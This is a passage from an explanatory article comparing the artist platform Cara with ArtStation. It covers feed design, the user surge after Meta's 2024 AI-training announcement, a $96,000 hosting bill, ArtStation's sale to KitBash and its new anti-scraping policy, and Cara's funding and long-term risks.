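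Cara members can read posts from the people they follow in chronological order and separate text posts from pictures, according to Creative Boom's *Everyone's talking about Cara... but is it any good?*. They can also follow someone's posts without the reposts. A later version of the app lets members create up to three custom tabs in the Explore section, according to Cara's App Store listing.

In 2024 Cara had no recommendation algorithm, while artists complained that Instagram's algorithm hid their posts from their own followers. ArtStation also has a recommendation algorithm and had added a disclosure about it to its terms of service by April 2024, according to its *AB-587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), filed with the state of California.

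Zhang told Creative Bloq that the problem of visibility largely comes from having billions of users who post about everything. She said Cara avoids it by being small and keeping to one subject, but she doesn't claim to have solved it. She wanted to add recommendations eventually, so that people could find work outside the dominant style. In 2024 Revoy expected artists who brought a big following from elsewhere to have an advantage even without recommendations, because a sidebar showed the most liked and most answered posts.

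Cara has job listings from large games companies and other studios, and artists can signal that they are open to work, according to My Modern Met's *Cara, the Anti-AI Social Media Platform for Artists*. ArtStation also has job listings, plus marketplaces where artists sell prints and digital products, and people in the games industry are used to looking there. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of the portfolio links in a long-running art feature on the games site Kotaku led to ArtStation.

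The photographer Thom Bartley told Creative Boom that Cara was of little use to him because "other creatives aren't my clients". That is a serious problem for a wedding photographer or a painter who sells to the public, but less so for a concept artist, whose next client may well be an art director on Cara.

### How Meta sent artists to Cara

In 2024 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, told users that it would start training AI on their posts on 26 June. Creative Boom said the plan covered anything people had uploaded, while PetaPixel described it more narrowly, as covering public posts, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said the company had the right to use. Users could object through their settings, but Creative Boom thought Meta had deliberately made this fiddly.

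Cara had about 40,000 users when the backlash began. A week later it had 650,000, according to My Modern Met, or 700,000, according to PetaPixel. These figures probably differ because the count was rising so fast each day. Creative Bloq reported that it passed one million within a few weeks.

Meta's plan triggered the move to Cara, but artists were already unhappy with Instagram for other reasons. In April, Creative Boom had declared that "Instagram is dead to us", citing falling engagement and the algorithm. Well-known artists such as Bobby Chiu and Aaron Blaise then moved to Cara, and others followed for fear of missing out. Revoy admits he was one of them, opening an account while writing his critique of the site and secretly hoping that it would make his audience "grow like crazy".

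Many of the newcomers never intended to leave Instagram. The artist Rob Lowe (Supermundane) joined Cara but kept his Instagram account after opting out of Meta's training, and he doubted that he had the energy to make Cara work. Jenn Ummi, who draws anime fan art, didn't join because her community and her job were on Instagram. Joining Cara also had no effect on the pictures an artist had already uploaded to Meta's platforms, so for anyone who stayed on both sites, opting out on Instagram mattered more than joining Cara.

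Zhang called the surge "a validation of the movement" and said it proved that a million people cared about artists' rights. It did show that the anger went well beyond a few activists, but registrations are a poor measure of how many people use a site, and there seems to be no public count of Cara's active users.

The surge seems to have been exceptional. Nanda's figure of 1.5 million registered users in August 2026 means that Cara added at most half a million in the roughly two years since, fewer than it gained in that one week. If the 12 million images scraped that month were everything on the site, Cara had about eight for each registered user. Active artists upload far more than that, so a large share of the accounts may be nearly empty.

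ArtStation has published more about its audience. In *The State of the Art*, an undated ArtStation talk, a speaker said ArtStation had just over 10.5 million registered users, 1.2 million artists' portfolios and 16.7 million projects. The site had about 200 million page views a month from five to six million people. About one registered user in nine had a portfolio, so the rest presumably came to look, comment or hire. At the same ratio, Cara would have about 170,000 portfolios, but this is only a guess, because artists may make up a larger share of users on a site that recruits them.

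### The $96,000 hosting bill

The rush made Cara slow and unreliable. Revoy thought Cara had more users than its equipment could handle, and Bartley found it so buggy that it was "pretty unusable". Zhang told Creative Bloq that in the first few weeks she slept once every other day. She also received a server bill of $96,000.

Cara ran on Vercel, a hosting company that automatically adds computing power as traffic grows and charges customers for what they use. This can keep a site online during a surge, but the bill keeps rising with usage. According to Trancy's *when your serverless computing bill goes parabolic*, a transcript of a video about the case, Vercel confirmed that the visitors were real, said it had emailed several warnings, and pointed out that Cara had not set a budget limit. That limit would have paused the project once spending reached a certain amount.

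Leaving out a limit was risky for a self-funded project, and the presenter treats it as an inexcusable mistake. But a limit would also have taken Cara offline in the week when hundreds of thousands of artists were trying to join, and many would not have come back. A higher limit with someone watching it would have been better than a low limit or none.

Comments, likes and notifications cost Cara the most, because each one sends requests to the database. Zhang said that image hosting made up only about 15 per cent of costs. The code was also inefficient, since the team had not written it for so many people. An advertising company earns more when people spend longer on its site, which pays for this activity. Cara has no advertising, so a post with 20,000 likes adds to its costs and brings in no money unless someone donates.

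It is unclear who paid the bill or whether Vercel reduced it. Zhang said only that the team was "handling it" and asked members not to ration their likes. The video compares the case with that of a customer of Netlify, a rival host, who was billed about $100,000 after an attack flooded a site with traffic. Netlify offered a discount, then waived the bill after the story spread. Cara had a weaker claim to the same treatment because its traffic came from real visitors.

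### ArtStation under new owners

Epic Games sold ArtStation and Sketchfab, a site for sharing 3D models, to KitBash, which makes digital assets and tools for 3D artists. Epic's *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab* (2026) dates the announcement to 10 August, three days before the first dataset of Cara's images appeared. ArtStation told members that they would still own their work and that their portfolios, Pro subscriptions, job listings and marketplaces would continue as before.

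The sale also affects Cara slightly. Its members can embed Sketchfab models in their posts, and that feature now depends on a company that also owns Cara's closest competitor.

Some artists worried about so many platforms having one owner, according to Creative Bloq's *What does the sale of ArtStation and Sketchfab mean for digital artists*, but more of them hoped that KitBash would change ArtStation's policy on AI. Within a month it did. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* describes the main changes:

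- ArtStation now applies the NoAI tag to every new project, and has added it to existing projects and profiles. Artists who want to allow AI training can turn it off.
- It is working with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, to block known AI crawlers and scraping tools. Ordinary search engines can still index portfolios.
- It has updated its terms of service to match, and its AI policy keeps the company's 2022 promise not to sell or license members' work to AI companies.

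The company now says that artists "should not have to opt in" to protection, as critics of its 2022 policy had argued. The change can't recover anything that scrapers have already taken. Plunkett makes the same point, and found that artists' reactions mostly ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late".

ArtStation's new defences have the same limits as Cara's. Cloudflare can most easily block crawlers it already knows about, and it may not know about a scraper written by one hobbyist. ArtStation acknowledged that it can't fully prevent people from scraping public artwork.

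ArtStation has changed much less on AI-generated images. It still allows members to post them, provided they own the work or have permission to publish it. Its marketplace requires a "CreatedWithAI" label on products that contain generative AI material. The label was optional when ArtStation introduced it in *AI Filters* (2023). Sellers could tick a box to apply it, and buyers could tick another to hide labelled products.

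ArtStation has now admitted that the label and the filters did not do enough to stop generated images from overwhelming its search and discovery pages. It promised better tools but gave no details or dates. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, reported that some artists saw banning the images as an easier solution, and that ArtStation didn't want to answer the question of whether to ban them.

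Cara's complaint that many platforms ignore their users' pleas is therefore partly out of date. It no longer applies to ArtStation's policy on training, but it still fairly describes ArtStation's response to calls for a ban on AI-generated work. An artist who cares mainly about training now has little reason to prefer Cara to ArtStation, except perhaps Cara's connection with Glaze. Cara still has the better rule for an art director tired of sorting through generated portfolios, and its detector, though it makes errors, doesn't rely on people to label their own work.

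Cara's remaining advantage depends on KitBash continuing to allow AI-generated images on ArtStation, a decision it could reverse at any time. If it did, ArtStation would offer most of what Cara does to an audience several times larger. Cara would then have to rely on artists' trust, which Plunkett thinks ArtStation has "a long way to go" to win back.

### Who runs Cara and pays for it

Zhang leads Cara, and volunteers build and run it with her. The app's seller is Cara Project, Inc. It is unclear who owns the company's shares.

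Zhang and Cara's members both fund the platform. Creative Boom calls it crowdfunded, while Nanda writes that Zhang funds it and that users can choose to donate. In 2024 Zhang described the app as built by "volunteers and my bank account". Cara doesn't appear to have published accounts showing how much comes from Zhang and how much from members.

Members can also make in-app purchases of $5 to $50. For $5 they can become a "Happy Supporter" or buy the developers a coffee, and for $50 they can become a "Patron of Cara" or buy ten coffees. Covering the $96,000 bill this way would have taken 19,200 purchases at $5, before Apple's commission. That is one purchase each from fewer than 3% of the users Cara had at the end of its busiest week, but people who join a free site don't usually pay for it, and Cara would need the money again for later bills. Creative Boom pointed out that Wikipedia is funded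 by donations but doubted that Cara would ever have a broad enough base to do the same.

In 2024 the team was also working on subscriptions, which Zhang hoped would show how far members could support the site. The August 2026 legal fund shows that supporters will give generously in an emergency, but that money is not meant for servers.

Zhang has been wary of venture capital, but she has not ruled it out. Venture capital firms buy part of a young company in the hope of selling their stake later at a large profit, and often want a say in how it is run. Zhang told Creative Bloq that she wanted to stay in control with or without investors, and that this "makes it a lot harder to fundraise". She was also talking to people she trusted who might give her money and leave her in charge.

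Another option was to register Cara as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a stated mission as well as to its shareholders. Investors could not then force it to put profit first. It is unclear whether Zhang did this. The status would not by itself prevent a sale, so who holds the shares matters more.

Zhang had a personal reason to hesitate about the alternative, raising money from the community. When she first said that Cara might need to raise funds, some people told her that taking venture capital would make her evil and that she should shut the site down instead. A minority who feel entitled to decide how Cara works have harassed her, and she expected them to feel even more entitled if the community paid for it. This may be why Cara asks for small, voluntary gifts, which don't give donors a formal say, although members without a say must trust her even more.

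### Could Cara be sold or shut down?

In 2024, Revoy objected that Cara was closed and centralised, and warned that its owners could sell it, add advertising or charge for visibility. He compared donating to Cara with giving money to a neighbour who is building a swimming pool and promises to let you swim in it. He wanted Cara to publish its code, put itself under a non-profit organisation and join a federated network such as Mastodon.

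Instagram and ArtStation are also closed and centralised, so this is not a reason to prefer them to Cara. ArtStation's recent history counts a little against Revoy, because its members got better protection from AI training after the site was sold. But it also supports his main point, since the policy changed when the owner did and a later owner could change it back.

Cara stayed out of such networks to protect its members' data. PCWPlus' *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát*, a Hungarian report on the first scrape, says that this decision significantly reduced Cara's income, and that Zhang considered artists' control of their data more important than profit. Protecting data is a reasonable argument against federation, but it doesn't explain why Cara couldn't publish its code or become a non-profit, since neither would require it to send pictures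 anywhere.

Revoy also complained that members could not export their data, which made them prisoners of the site. It is unclear whether Cara has added an export since then. Artists normally have their own copies of their pictures, but by leaving they would lose their followers, conversations and the work of arranging a portfolio. Revoy's preferred alternative solves only part of this. As he acknowledged in a correction, people who change servers on Mastodon can take their followers with them but not their old posts.

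Cara's dependence on Zhang is a more immediate danger than a sale. She funds the site, leads the team and speaks for it in public, and she is also taking part in two class actions. In August 2026 she told Nanda that her hair was falling out in clumps, partly from the stress of fighting the scrapers. Volunteers can also leave whenever they like, and their replacements would need time to learn how the site works.

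Cara has been open since January 2023 and has survived a more than twentyfold surge in users, a bill that could have ended it and three scrapes in one month. But it has no known cash reserves, and it is unclear who would take over if Zhang had to stop. Artists who remember CGHub's closure have good reason to keep a second portfolio elsewhere.
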